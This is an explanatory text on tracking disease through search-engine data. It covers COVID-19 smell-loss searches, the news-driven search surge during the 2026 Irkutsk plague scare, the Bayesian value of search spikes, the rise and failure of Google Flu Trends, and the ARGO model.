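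On 16 March 2020, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* published an interview in which the virologist Hendrik Streeck described loss of smell and taste as symptoms of COVID-19, and media around the world reported it. In *Assessment of the Impact of Media Coverage on COVID-19–Related Google Trends Data*, Sousa-Pinto, Anto and colleagues (2020) examined when searches for anosmia (loss of smell) started to rise in 17 countries. The rise started in the week of the interview in ten countries and a week later in five more. Searches peaked in the same week in all but two countries, whatever the stage of the local epidemic. Weekly data cannot show whether searches began rising before or after the interview that week, but local infections are very unlikely to explain why they peaked simultaneously in Australia and Spain.

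Sousa-Pinto and colleagues then looked only at the period from each country's first confirmed case to 15 March, when few people knew that COVID-19 could affect smell. The table gives the correlation between new cases and searches for loss of smell or taste in that period.

| Country | Cases per million by 15 March | Correlation of searches with new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 411 | 0.80 |
| Spain | 170 | 0.57 |
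| France | 81 | 0.55 |
| Germany | 58 | 0.00 |
| Portugal | 24 | −0.31 |
| United Kingdom | 21 | 0.74 |
| United States | 11 | −0.08 |
| Brazil | 1 | −0.01 |

The equation predicts this pattern. When the symptom gets little news coverage, searches mostly reflect illness where enough people are ill, and noise elsewhere. Britain does not fit, perhaps because it had more infections than its tests had found. The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, since any two series that both rise for three weeks will correlate. Still, Italian searches probably did reflect illness for a week or two.

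Asseo, Fierro and colleagues (2020), in *Tracking COVID-19 using taste and smell loss Google searches*, tested this by comparing regions rather than following one country over time. They asked whether the regions with the most new cases per inhabitant also had the most searches. In Italy, the correlation for loss of smell was 0.97 in the week of 11–17 March, and searches had begun to rise before the first media reports. Across US states, it reached 0.74 in the first week of April. In the other weeks they tested, including one in May and one in August, the correlations were low or too uncertain to interpret.

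In the second American wave, cases rose from mid-June to a peak on 17 July, but searches for smell loss did not follow them. By then the symptom was common knowledge, so people who lost their sense of smell had less need to look it up. In the equation, $a$ had fallen, and $c$ probably had too.

Asseo and colleagues also counted online news articles that mentioned the symptom. From March to August, the correlation between articles and smell-loss searches was 0.50 in the United States and 0.17 in Italy. It was higher in the United States because the news arrived there before most of the infections did. But even a correlation of 0.50 means that article counts account for only a quarter of the variation in searches.

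Tweets were ambiguous in the same way. According to *Assessment of the Early Detection of Anosmia and Ageusia Symptoms in COVID-19*, the number of tweets about loss of smell correlated at 0.87 with the number of news articles, with no lag. Tweets began to rise a few days before the articles did, which could mean patients noticed the symptom first or Twitter users reacted faster than newspapers.

### Forecasting in both directions

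People look up a symptom before they get a test result, so if illness drives searches, searches should help to predict reported cases. If news drives searches, reported cases should help to predict searches. Velichko and Mahmoud (2026), in *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series*, tested both directions for eight pairs of series.

They used a machine-learning model to forecast each series 1 to 14 days ahead from its own last 14 days, then added the last 14 days of the other series and measured how much the error changed. They repeated this in overlapping 400-day windows, training on the first 60% of each window and testing on the rest. The table gives their average results, converted to percentage changes in root mean squared error, so negative numbers are improvements.

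| Search term and official series | Official series, after adding searches | Searches, after adding official series |
|---|---|---|
| "Loss of smell" and cases, US | −10% | +2% |
| "Covid vaccine" and vaccinations, US | −3% | +16% |
| "Loss of smell" and cases, world | −2% | +2% |
| "Lockdown" and strictness of restrictions, US | −1% | +23% |
| "Covid symptoms" and hospital patients, US | +2% | +10% |
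| "Covid test" and share of positive tests, US | +7% | −2% |
| "Covid symptoms" and cases, world | +10% | +20% |
| "Flu" and COVID-19 cases, US | +15% | +24% |

Search data reduced the forecast error for four of the eight official series, but only searches for loss of smell in the United States reduced it much. The reduction grew from about 1% for forecasts one day ahead to 18% for those two weeks ahead. The official series improved forecasts of searches in only one pair. At first sight, this suggests that searches rose because of illness rather than news.

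These results call for caution. Searches for loss of smell improved the forecasts in only 64% of the windows, and neighbouring windows share 399 of their 400 days, so these are far from hundreds of independent confirmations. The model was built from decision trees, which cannot predict a value above the highest in their training data, so the forecasts without searches may have been poor when a new wave exceeded all earlier ones. The case figures came from an archive saved in August 2024, which includes corrections that a forecaster at the time would not have had.

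The weak result in the other direction, from cases to searches, does not rule out news-driven searching either. A headline can double searches within hours and be forgotten in three days, and case numbers from the previous two weeks are little help in predicting when the next headline will come. Velichko and Mahmoud describe both routes, from infection to search and from reported cases to news to search, and say they cannot identify either as the cause from their forecasts.

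They also tested whether the second series changed the distribution of the errors, even where it did not make them smaller. They sorted the errors into 16 bins and calculated the entropy, which is high when errors spread evenly over the bins and low when they cluster in a few. By this measure, cases did affect the forecasts of smell-loss searches. But the measure also showed an effect in both directions between "flu" searches and COVID-19 cases, a pair included as a check for shared seasonal patterns, so it is unclear what the measure adds for someone who wants an accurate estimate.

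### Partial remedies

Researchers have several ways to reduce the news term, and each works only under certain conditions.

One way to reduce the effect of news on search data is to track symptom words instead of disease names. Healthy people who hear about an outbreak are more likely to search for "plague" than for "coughing blood". However, symptom words pick up more unrelated searches, because symptoms such as cough have many causes. They also become less useful once the press publishes a list of symptoms, as it did with loss of smell. Sousa-Pinto and colleagues found that in 2020 even searches for "cough" peaked at about the same time as searches for "coronavirus" in country after country, regardless of how many people were infected.

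Another is to compare the place of interest with the rest of the country. If national news raises searches equally in region $i$ and region $j$, subtracting one series from the other removes it:

$$S_{i,t} - S_{j,t} = (B_{i,t} - B_{j,t}) + a(E_{i,t} - E_{j,t})$$

Suppose two regions normally have 10 searches per million, and after a television report one has 70 and the other 50. The difference of 20 reflects illness, however large the effect of the report was. The correlation of 0.97 across Italian regions is therefore more persuasive than a similar figure for Italy as a whole would be.

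The subtraction requires both series to be on the same scale, and separate downloads from Google Trends are not. It also assumes that everyone reacts equally to the news. People who live near a reported outbreak have more reason to worry, and their local newspaper will write more about it, as happened with Legionella in Parma. A local excess of searches may therefore reflect only greater fear in that area.

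A third remedy is to add a count of news articles to the model as a stand-in for $N_t$. The model can then separate the effect of news from that of illness if coverage sometimes changes when cases do not. If the two always rise together, many combinations of $a$ and $b$ fit the data equally well. Article counts are also incomplete. Asseo and colleagues' database left out television, radio and print, and no database of articles covers private messages.

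Another useful check is to look at search terms that should not respond to the event. Asseo and colleagues found that searches for loss of hearing and loss of sight, neither of which was a known symptom of COVID-19, correlated only weakly with cases across US states. That makes it less likely that people in badly hit states were looking up more health problems of every kind. It does not rule out the possibility that news about loss of smell prompted people to search for it.

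### The Irkutsk plague scare

All of these difficulties arose together in Siberia in October 2026. According to the World Health Organization notice *Pneumonia of undetermined etiology* (2026), an employee of the Irkutsk Antiplague Research Institute entered hospital with severe pneumonia on 29 September and died on 2 October. Media reports said the suspected cause was pneumonic plague caught at work. This form of plague infects the lungs and can spread through coughing.

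The reports spread in conditions that favoured rumour. Meduza, an independent Russian news site, reported in *A 28-year-old plague researcher died in Russia* (2026) that the authorities isolated about 200 contacts and imposed restrictions at the hospital in Shelekhov, a city near Irkutsk. Pro-government outlets published the plague story and then deleted it, while officials denied that plague was involved. On 3 October, officials in the nearby town of Baikalsk urged people on Telegram not to travel to Shelekhov, then deleted the message. In one account the patient had returned from Thailand, and in another she had broken a test tube in the laboratory.

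Meduza's *Google searches for ‘plague’ in Russia surge 2,800% after hospital quarantines* (2026) reports that searches in Russia for "чума" (plague) rose by about 2,800% in the week from 29 September to 5 October. The surge began after the news of the hospital quarantine. Russia had at most one case of plague, so news drove practically the whole increase. The series was probably quite a good measure of public alarm.

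The official investigation found no outbreak. By 7 October, the Russian health agency had finished observing more than 90% of the contacts, and nearly 5,000 laboratory tests had found no dangerous microorganisms, according to Xinhua's *No epidemic risks from pneumonia case in Russia's Irkutsk* (2026). The next day, Russia said it had completed checks on all contacts (The Moscow Times, *Russia Says Checks Following Siberian Plague Lab Death Are Complete*, 2026). WHO found no evidence of ongoing transmission and said that none of the contacts had developed symptoms.

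The cause of death remained undetermined. The regional governor said that the patient had community-acquired pneumonia, according to Meduza's *Siberian governor announces ‘all-clear’ following death of Russian plague research institute employee* (2026), but that term describes a lung illness and where the patient caught it without identifying the microbe. WHO called the lack of a confirmed diagnosis a key uncertainty, and its assessment relies on information from the Russian authorities, who had an obvious interest in calming the public. Spread matters more than the diagnosis for judging the search data, because a single patient cannot visibly raise a whole city's searches.

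Meanwhile, claims were circulating online that symptom searches had risen before anyone had heard of the case. On 8 October, Mark (2026) posted screenshots said to show this in *Searches for pneumonia and cough spiked on Sept 22 in irkutsk*, but did not include the underlying data. The supposed rise came a week before the patient entered hospital and, going by the date in the post's title, several days before the suspected laboratory accident. For illness to explain a rise that early, an earlier release or an outbreak already under way must have left enough people coughing to affect the search index, but nobody has reported such patients.

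The late-September rise in searches for "cough" and "pneumonia" in Irkutsk may have a more ordinary cause, since colds become more common as the Siberian autumn begins. It may also be noise, as Google suggested about the graphs that people shared after the Bondi Beach attack. Anyone who wanted to test the claim could have compared several samples of searches for the same words in neighbouring regions and in earlier Septembers. Yandex's Wordstat would have been a good second source, but its daily figures for 22 September were available for only 60 days, until around 21 November.

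### The chance of an outbreak after a spike

Suppose the rise was real and not an artefact of sampling. How much should it have worried anyone? Bayes' theorem gives the answer, if one knows how often outbreaks happen and how often searches spike with and without them. All the inputs in this example are invented. In a given place and period, the chance of an outbreak before looking at any searches (the prior) is 1 in 1,000. Symptom searches spike in 60% of outbreaks and in 5% of periods without one. Then

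$$P(\text{outbreak} \mid \text{spike}) = \frac{0.001 \times 0.60}{0.001 \times 0.60 + 0.999 \times 0.05} \approx 0.012$$

The chance of an outbreak after a spike is about 1.2%, which is low but about twelve times the usual 0.1%. In 100,000 such periods there would be 100 outbreaks, 60 of them with a spike, and 4,995 spikes with no outbreak.

The result depends heavily on the prior. If the prior were 1 in 10 because doctors had already reported a cluster of unusual pneumonia, the same spike would raise the chance to 57%. For plague, a low prior seems right. *Top Forecasters On The Plague* (Alexander, 2026) collects three forecasts made after the Irkutsk death, one by a team of experienced human forecasters and two by AI systems. They put the chance of more than 1,000 plague deaths worldwide within about a year at 0.2% to 1%. These forecasts don't supply a prior for Irkutsk, because a local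 outbreak would be a much smaller event, but they suggest that a frightening report rarely turns into an epidemic.

A second spike in another word would raise the chance from 1.2% to about 13% if it were independent of the first and equally informative. But searches for different words tend to rise and fall together. In Asseo and colleagues' American data, searches for loss of smell and loss of taste had a correlation of 0.95. If the same television report prompts people to look up both symptoms, the second spike adds almost no information.

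News weakens the evidence further. Once newspapers have printed the word "plague", searches for it will spike whether or not there is an outbreak. If the chance of a spike is 95% with an outbreak and 90% without, a spike raises the probability of an outbreak only from 0.1% to 0.106%. The timing of the screenshots mattered so much to the people who shared them because symptom searches from before the news would have been far better evidence than the 2,800% rise after it.

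### Looking at many words over many days

The calculation above assumes that someone chose a word and a date before looking at the data. People who look for early signs after an event can try "cough", "fever", "pneumonia" and other words, and accept a rise in any of these searches on any day in the preceding two weeks.

Suppose, again with invented inputs, that they check ten words over 14 days, and that each word has a 2% chance of a spike on any day for no particular reason. That makes 140 chances. If they are all independent, the probability of at least one spike is

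$$1 - 0.98^{140} \approx 0.94$$

On average they would find nearly three. There are fewer separate chances if some of the words rise and fall together. If all ten always spike on the same days, only 14 chances remain and the probability drops to 25%, which is still high for something that could be mistaken for a warning of plague.

Finding a spike in this way is therefore very weak evidence of an outbreak. Even if an outbreak always produced a spike, one would also appear 94% of the time without an outbreak, so the probability of an outbreak would barely rise from the prior of 1 in 1,000. Keeping the chance of any false spike at 5% across all 140 looks would require a threshold that a series crosses on only about 1 in 2,700 ordinary days.

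In *Utilizing Dynamic Time Warping for Pandemic Surveillance*, Lopez, Hung and Estuar (2025) tried 320 combinations of settings to match Manila's searches to its COVID-19 cases and highlighted the best. Some combination out of 320 will fit well by luck, so we can't tell from the best score alone how well those settings would have tracked the next wave.

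## Google Flu Trends: how it was built and why it failed

Google launched Google Flu Trends in November 2008. The site gave a daily estimate of influenza-like illness (ILI) in the United States, calculated entirely from Google searches, and it eventually covered 29 countries. In ordinary flu seasons, the early estimates matched the official figures closely. But the estimates missed the first wave of the 2009 flu pandemic, and in January 2013 they were more than double the official figure. Google stopped publishing them in 2015.

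### Choosing 45 queries out of 50 million

Polgreen and colleagues had decided for themselves which Yahoo searches to count. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, automated the choice and used no prior knowledge of flu. The team, from Google and the CDC, worked in five steps:

1. They counted how often people in each US state searched for each of the 50 million most common queries, week by week from 2003 to 2008. They counted exact wordings, so "indications of flu" and "flu indications" were separate queries.
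2. They divided each count by all searches in the same place and week.
3. They tested each query alone in the nine regions for which the CDC published ILI figures. They fitted an equation to three quarters of the weeks and measured the correlation between its estimates and the CDC's figures in the remaining quarter. They did this four times, leaving out a different quarter each time, so each query received 36 correlations, which they combined into one score.
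4. They ranked the queries by score and added up the top ones, trying different numbers of queries. The total of the top 45 gave the best estimates for weeks left out of the fitting.
5. They fitted one final equation, the same for all regions, to this total.

The final equation was

$$\text{logit}(P) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{logit}(Q) + \varepsilon, \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

$P$ is the share of doctor visits that are for ILI, and $Q$ is the share of searches that match any of the 45 queries. $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ are estimated from past data, and $\varepsilon$ is the error. The logit, or log-odds, keeps the estimate of $P$ between 0 and 100%.

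When both shares are small, the equation simplifies to $P \approx e^{\beta_0} Q^{\beta_1}$. If $\beta_1$ is about 1, doubling the searches doubles the estimated illness, whatever made people search. The equation has no term for the time of year or for the latest official figure. The 45 queries also have no individual weights, so the most common ones dominate the total.

Ginsberg and colleagues chose the queries and fitted the equation using the weeks from 28 September 2003 to 11 March 2007, which gave 128 data points per region, or 1,152 in all. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.90 with the CDC's figures, ranging from 0.80 to 0.96 across regions. The team had set aside 42 later weeks, from 18 March 2007 to 11 May 2008, for an out-of-sample test. In that test, the average correlation was 0.97, and no region was below 0.92.

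This was a real test, but it covered little more than one ordinary flu season, did not compare the model with a baseline, and used correlation, which does not detect errors in scale. The CDC also published no figures for weeks outside the flu season, so the model had no data on how people search when flu spreads in summer.

All 45 queries had some connection with flu, but 19 of the 55 next-highest-scoring queries did not, and those 19 made up more than half of that group's search volume. They included searches about high school basketball and "oscar nominations", which ranked 81st. With 50 million candidates, some matches will be accidental. Requiring a query to fit nine regions helps exclude accidental matches confined to one region, but helps much less with searches that rise everywhere each winter.

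### The missed wave of 2009

In April 2009, a new flu strain, known as swine flu, spread from Mexico to the United States. From May to August, Google's US estimates stayed below the level expected for the season.

Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, measured this and later errors. For each epidemic, they added up the ILI above the level expected for the time of year, separately for the official data and Google's estimates. The official data came from the CDC for the country and the Mid-Atlantic states, and from emergency departments for New York City. The table gives Google's total as a percentage of the official total.

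| Epidemic and model | United States | Mid-Atlantic | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009, original model | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Spring 2009, revised model (calculated afterwards) | 94% | 71% | 28% |
| Autumn 2009, revised model | 74% | 77% | 92% |
| 2012–13, revised model | 268% | 208% | 296% |

New York City had its worst epidemic of the decade in spring 2009. At the peak, 14.3% of visits to its emergency departments were for influenza-like illness (ILI), while Google's estimate for New York State peaked at 1.4%. Two differences in the data may explain part of this tenfold gap, but hardly all of it. Google built the model to match visits to ordinary doctors, and people sought care for milder symptoms than usual in the first weeks of the pandemic.

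Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, looked for the cause. They worked at Google and the CDC and could see the list of queries, which Google kept secret. They compared the original model with a revised one that Google introduced on 24 September 2009. The revised model used about 160 queries, and Google had fitted it to data that included the first months of the pandemic. The next table shows the kinds of searches each model used.

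| Type of query (example) | Share of search volume, original model | Share of search volume, revised model |
|---|---|---|
| Complication of flu ("pnumonia", misspelled) | 42% | 6% |
| Related disease ("strep throat") | 16% | under 1% |
| Cold or flu remedy ("robitussin") | 12% | 4% |
| Antibiotic ("amoxicillin") | 12% | 0% |
| Symptoms of a complication ("symptoms of bronchitis") | 6% | 11% |
| Specific flu symptom ("fever") | 6% | 39% |
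| General flu symptoms ("early signs of the flu") | 2% | 30% |
| Name for flu ("influenza a") | under 1% | 3% |

The original model depended mostly on searches about complications, other diseases and medicines. These searches normally rise and fall with flu, partly because flu can lead to pneumonia and partly because other infections spread in the same months. This relation did not hold in 2009. Cook and colleagues made estimates from single queries and found that those from "symptoms of flu" continued to match the CDC's figures throughout the pandemic, while those from "symptoms of bronchitis" and "symptoms of pneumonia" were clearly too low.

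For the spring wave, the correlation with the CDC's figures was 0.29 for the original model and 0.95 for the revised one. But Google had fitted the revised model to that same wave, so the 0.95 is weak evidence of how well it would do in future. The revised model did well in its first fair test, the following autumn. It put the national peak in the right week, at 7.1% of doctor visits against the CDC's 7.7%. In New York City, however, its estimates peaked three weeks too early.

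Cook and colleagues concluded that both models had performed well during the pandemic, largely because their correlations over the whole period were above 0.9. Olson and colleagues objected that such correlations hide errors of scale. Correlations also depend heavily on which weeks are included. For the original model's spring estimates, Olson and colleagues calculated an $R^2$ of 0.91, or a correlation of about 0.95, while Cook and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.29. Most of the difference is probably because Cook and colleagues started about four weeks earlier and left out two weeks of intense media coverage. The estimates included only 3% of the excess illness, an error that neither correlation measures.

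Olson and colleagues also suggest that patients' ages may have mattered, since the 2009 virus mainly infected young people. A parent may search on behalf of a sick child, and Google's data do not include anyone's age. This remains a conjecture because they do not break down the errors by age group.

### More than double the official figure

The revised model then ran for three years without drawing much attention. In January 2013, Winstein plotted its estimates beside the CDC's figures in *Google Flu Trends appears to be overstating 2012-13 U.S. flu intensity* and found a gap of 6.3 percentage points for the week ending 19 January. *Google Disease Trends*, Google's own account by Copeland, Romano and colleagues, published later that year, gives the gap for that week as 6.04 points, probably because the CDC had revised its figure in the meantime.

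Their account includes the estimates Google published and those that other versions of the model would have produced. The elastic net in the last column is a type of regression that weights each query separately and drops queries that add little to the estimate.

| Week starting | CDC figure | Published estimate | Same model, retrained on 2003–2012 | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2012 | 6.07% | 7.90% | 6.17% | 5.26% |
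| 30 December | 4.65% | 8.62% | 6.38% | 5.15% |
| 6 January 2013 | 4.33% | 10.11% | 7.62% | 6.20% |
| 13 January | 4.52% | 10.56% | 8.21% | 5.82% |
| 20 January | 4.22% | 9.41% | 7.44% | 5.39% |

In the 2012–13 season, the published estimate kept rising for three weeks after the CDC's figure had peaked. According to Olson and colleagues, it also put the start of the season eight weeks too early. Copeland and colleagues say their main goals were to get the start and peak of the season right, and that the number of cases was generally secondary. The estimate failed by that standard too.

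Repeating the CDC's figure from two weeks earlier would have been much more accurate in these weeks. Its mean absolute error over the last three rows is 0.7 points, compared with 5.7 for the published estimates and 1.4 for the elastic net. The comparison somewhat favors this baseline, because ILI was nearly flat in January and the calculation uses revised CDC figures.

The problem had started before that winter. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, report that the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013. In the first week of 2012, the estimate was 65% above the CDC's figure. Few people noticed because flu levels were low, so the gap was only about 1 percentage point.

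An estimate that was too high one week was also usually too high the next, so a forecaster could have used delayed CDC reports to measure the recent error and subtract it. Google's model used no CDC reports once the season had begun. In a test by the same researchers, a simple projection from delayed CDC figures and the time of year had a mean absolute error of 0.31 points, against 0.49 for Google's estimates. Even three-week-old CDC data were a better guide to the current level of flu than Google's estimates.

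Lazer and colleagues coined the phrase "big data hubris" for the assumption that a huge new dataset can replace traditional data instead of supplementing them. The phrase fits Google Flu Trends, which did not use the best available predictor of this week's flu, the level of flu a few weeks ago.

### What caused the errors

Critics and Google have offered four main explanations for the errors: seasonal search terms, a model that Google did not recalibrate, media coverage, and changes to Google's search pages. There is direct evidence that the choice of search terms contributed to the 2009 error and that recalibration would have greatly reduced the error in 2012–13. The evidence for the other two explanations is circumstantial.

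Lazer called the original model "part flu detector, and part winter detector" in Live Science's *Data Fail! How Google Flu Trends Fell Way Short*. Queries such as "high school basketball" ranked too low to be among the 45 in the model. The article says Google removed them as obviously spurious, but Ginsberg and colleagues describe no such removal. The words that caused trouble were less obviously spurious, such as "bronchitis", which has a real medical link to flu, though the link was weaker in 2009.

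Santillana, Zhang and colleagues (2014) show in *What Can Digital Disease Detection Learn* how easily irrelevant search terms can correlate with flu. They used Google Correlate, a public tool that found searches matching a given series, to list the 100 terms that best matched the CDC's flu figures up to March 2009. The list included "harlem globetrotters", "college basketball standings" and "spring break dates". It was not the list Google used for Flu Trends, which has never been public.

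However, seasonal search terms are a poor explanation for the 2012–13 error. A model that partly measures winter rather than flu should produce estimates close to those of an average winter, but Google's estimates showed by far the most severe flu season in a decade.

Google's own table provides the best evidence that the lack of recalibration contributed to the failure. Over the five weeks, the published estimates were off by an average of 4.6 points. Retraining the same kind of model on data up to 2012 reduces this to 2.4 points, so about half of the error came from using a model that Google had last fitted in 2009. The elastic net reduces it to 1.1 points. Google calculated these alternatives after the season, when it knew what had gone wrong, so they may look better than they would have in live use.

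Google has given conflicting accounts of how often it updated the model. Cook and colleagues wrote in 2011 that Google updated it every year. Copeland and colleagues wrote that it did not, because the 2009 version had performed well in the following years.

Santillana and colleagues refitted a model every week, using only CDC figures at least two weeks old, and gave each of their 100 search terms its own weight. For 2012–13, they report a root mean squared error of 0.9 percentage points, against 2.2 for Google, and a slightly lower correlation, 0.919 against 0.927. The model still overestimated the peak, at 7.7% instead of 6.1%, but after two weeks the new CDC data began to correct the weights, for example by lowering the weight of "flu incubation" and raising that of "flu symptoms".

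This does not isolate the effect of recalibration, because Santillana and colleagues also changed how the terms entered the equation. Their large advantage for autumn 2009 is misleading too, because they compared their model with Google's original one, which predicted a peak of 4.3%. Google had already replaced that model in September. The revised model had a root mean squared error of 0.7 points for roughly the same period, close to the 0.6 for Santillana and colleagues' model.

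Recalibrating the model would have limited its errors, but the failure to recalibrate does not explain why the relation between searches and flu changed.

Copeland and colleagues blame searches prompted by news coverage. The 2012–13 season was early and severe, and New York State declared a public-health emergency in January. Google recorded more flu-related searches in early 2013 than ever before, according to eWeek's *Google Refining Flu Spread Methodology as Flu Season Approaches*. The estimates kept rising for three weeks while visits to doctors fell, as one would expect if worried but healthy people were searching.

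Google's engineers had observed that most bursts of searches caused by news lasted three to seven days, so they designed a filter for short spikes. It did not catch searches that stayed high for a whole season. The engineers also knew that publicity could affect the data. When *The New York Times* printed one of the model's queries in 2008, searches for it rose immediately, which is one reason Google gave for keeping the list of queries secret.

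Lazer and colleagues doubt that the media were the main cause of the errors. Google's evidence was a graph of news coverage and errors labelled 2004 to 2013, but the news data seem to begin only in 2010, so they leave out the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the swine flu pandemic. Coverage was probably at least as heavy during those events, and the 2009 model's estimates were fairly accurate. Google did not release the news data or say where they came from.

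Google had fitted the 2009 model to data from both of those periods, which weakens that objection. Good estimates for weeks used in the fitting do not show that the model would stay accurate in a new media panic. The errors of 2011–12 are a stronger objection, because they came in a season without unusual coverage. Media coverage probably added to the peak in January 2013, but it cannot account for 100 weeks of overestimates.

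Google's repair after 2009 may have made the model more sensitive to news. Queries containing the word "flu" made up 2% of the search volume in the original model and 38% in the revised one. As with "plague", healthy people who follow the news tend to search for a disease by name. Copeland and colleagues say the update may have had side effects but do not say whether it did.

**Changes to Google's search pages.** In June 2011, Google announced that it had begun to suggest related searches, so someone who looked up flu might be offered a search for flu treatments. In February 2012, it announced that searches for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough" would bring up a list of possible diagnoses. Each change could have increased flu-related searches without any increase in illness.

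The timing fits, since the long run of overestimates began in August 2011. Searches for flu treatments and for the difference between a cold and flu also rose and fell with Google's errors. But nobody outside Google could check whether the model used those searches. Google has also published no comparison of users who saw the suggestions with users who did not, so the timing could be a coincidence.

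### The updates and the end of the public site

Google introduced a new model for the 2013–14 season that used the elastic net and corrected for heavy news coverage. Its estimates were lower and generally more accurate than the old model's. According to Lazer and colleagues, they were still too high in 23 of 31 weeks, and the peak was about 30% too high. The new model's mean absolute error was 0.21 points, compared with 0.23 for a model that used only delayed CDC figures and the time of year. That difference was too small to be statistically significant over so few weeks.

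Outsiders also had trouble checking the new estimates against the old ones. Lazer and colleagues found that a file labelled as the 2009 model's results contained those of the 2008 model. They could confirm this only with an archived copy of the website. They tried to ask Google about it but could not find anyone to contact.

In October 2014, *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine* (Stefansen, 2014) announced a US model that used the CDC's figures throughout the season, which removed the most criticised feature of the old design. But *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) found no marked improvement over earlier versions in the 2014–15 season.

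Google closed the public Flu Trends site on 20 August 2015, according to its post *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015), and offered the data to research groups at the CDC, Columbia University and Boston Children's Hospital instead. The company told MobiHealthNews, in *Google Flu Trends website shuts down*, that the closure was not because it doubted the data's accuracy. Kandula and Shaman suspect that bad publicity contributed to the decision.

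Google researchers Mulc and Steele (2024) later revisited the problem in *Compressing Search with Language Models*. They used language models to condense all search terms into a compact numerical summary, so they did not have to choose a list of flu queries. They report accurate estimates of US flu rates from search data alone.

### Was it only meant as a complement?

Defenders of Google Flu Trends say that critics judged it by the wrong standard. Ginsberg and colleagues wrote that the system was "not designed to be a replacement for traditional surveillance networks", and Google repeated the sentence in 2014. Ginsberg and colleagues also disclosed the method's main weakness, warning that panic among healthy people could inflate the estimates in a pandemic and that a recall of a popular flu medicine could cause a false alarm.

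Lyn Finelli, who was in charge of flu surveillance at the CDC, used Google Flu Trends as a complement to official data. She said in Nature's *When Google got flu wrong* that she looked at it "all the time" in case it showed something the other systems had missed.

Other statements by Google went further. Copeland and colleagues name public health officials as an important audience and mention decisions about how much vaccine to stock, which depend heavily on the size of an epidemic. Stefansen wrote that the estimates could be "incredibly helpful for countries that don't have official flu tracking". Such countries would have had no official data for the estimates to complement or for Google to fit the model to, and Copeland and colleagues acknowledge that Google could only choose countries that already had official figures.

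The design does not fit well with the defence that Google Flu Trends was meant to complement official data either. Until 2014, Google published an estimate that ignored the latest official data and left users to combine the two. In New York City, the estimates were also no faster than emergency department data, which had the same delay of about one day and were more accurate.

Kandula and Shaman offer the best defence of the data itself. Most critics had compared Google's estimates with final CDC figures, which officials did not have at the time. Kandula and Shaman also measured how far the CDC's first figures for each week were from the final ones. Excluding 2012–13, the mean squared error of Google's estimates was 2.5 times that of the CDC's first figures, which makes the root mean squared error about 1.6 times as large. This is a respectable result, because Google's estimates came out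 about a week earlier.

They then corrected Google's estimates using the CDC's figures from the previous three weeks. This reduced the squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13, and made the estimates more accurate than the CDC's own first figures. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* likewise found that using Google's estimates alongside past flu levels reduced the out-of-sample error by 16% to 53%, depending on how many past weeks the model was fitted to. But *Twitter Improves Influenza Forecasting* found that Google's estimates made forecasts worse. On balance, the searches contained useful information about flu, but for its first six years Google Flu Trends published US estimates without the correction needed to use it well.

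## Combining search data with official disease counts

The engineers who built Google Flu Trends asked whether search volume tracks flu activity. After the system made errors, researchers took up the harder question of whether search data improve an estimate that already uses the latest official counts.

Flu changes slowly in most weeks, so searches can follow the official series closely and still add nothing to last week's count.

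The way to find out is to build two models that differ only in whether they include searches, and to compare their errors $E$ on new data:

$$\text{gain} = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{with searches}}}{E_{\text{without searches}}}$$

If a model without search data has an error of 0.20 percentage points and a model with search data has an error of 0.15, the second model's error is 25% lower. If the models also differ in other ways, part of that reduction may come from those differences.

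### ARGO

Yang, Santillana and Kou designed ARGO (AutoRegression with GOogle search data) to combine the two sources, and described it in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (2015). Its equation is

$$y_t = c + \sum_{k=1}^{52} a_k\, y_{t-k} + \sum_{m=1}^{100} b_m\, x_{m,t} + e_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the logit of the share of doctor visits for influenza-like illness (ILI) in week $t$, the same transformation Google used, and $x_{m,t}$ is the logarithm of the search volume for term $m$. The constant $c$ and the weights $a_k$ and $b_m$ come from past data, and $e_t$ is the error.

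The first sum contains the ILI figures for the past 52 weeks, which Google's original model did not use. The latest figure shows how much flu there was last week, and those from half a year and a year ago reflect the season. The second sum gives each of 100 search terms its own weight, where Google had added all its queries into a single total, so one misleading term need not make the others less useful. Yang and colleagues also refit the weights every week on the most recent 104 weeks of data, so that the model can adjust to changes in how people search.

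This creates a new problem. The model has 152 weights but only 104 weeks of data, so many different sets of weights would fit those weeks perfectly, and most of them would predict the next week badly. Yang and colleagues therefore use the lasso, which picks the weights that minimise

$$\sum_{t} e_t^2 + \lambda \left( \sum_{k=1}^{52} |a_k| + \sum_{m=1}^{100} |b_m| \right)$$

The first part is the squared error over the 104 weeks. The second is a penalty on the size of the weights, which grows with $\lambda$. A search term gets a nonzero weight only if that weight reduces the squared error by more than it adds to the penalty. In an average week, ARGO used 14 of the 100 terms. The list for 2009 included "basketball standings" and "march vacation", but the model often gave these a weight of zero.

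The theory behind the equation assumes that illness causes searches and that, for a given level of illness, one week's searches do not depend on any other week's. A news story that keeps people searching for a month breaks this assumption. Refitting the equation limits the resulting errors, but only after official figures have revealed them.

Yang and colleagues tested ARGO on the weeks from 29 March 2009 to 11 July 2015. For each estimate, they used official figures only up to the week before. The table gives the mean absolute error relative to that of a rule that repeats last week's figure, so values below 1 mean a smaller error than that rule's.

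| Model | Whole period | 2009 pandemic | 2010–11 | 2011–12 | 2012–13 | 2013–14 | 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGO | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Past ILI only (three weeks) | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Past ILI (three weeks) and Google Flu Trends | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 1.31 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
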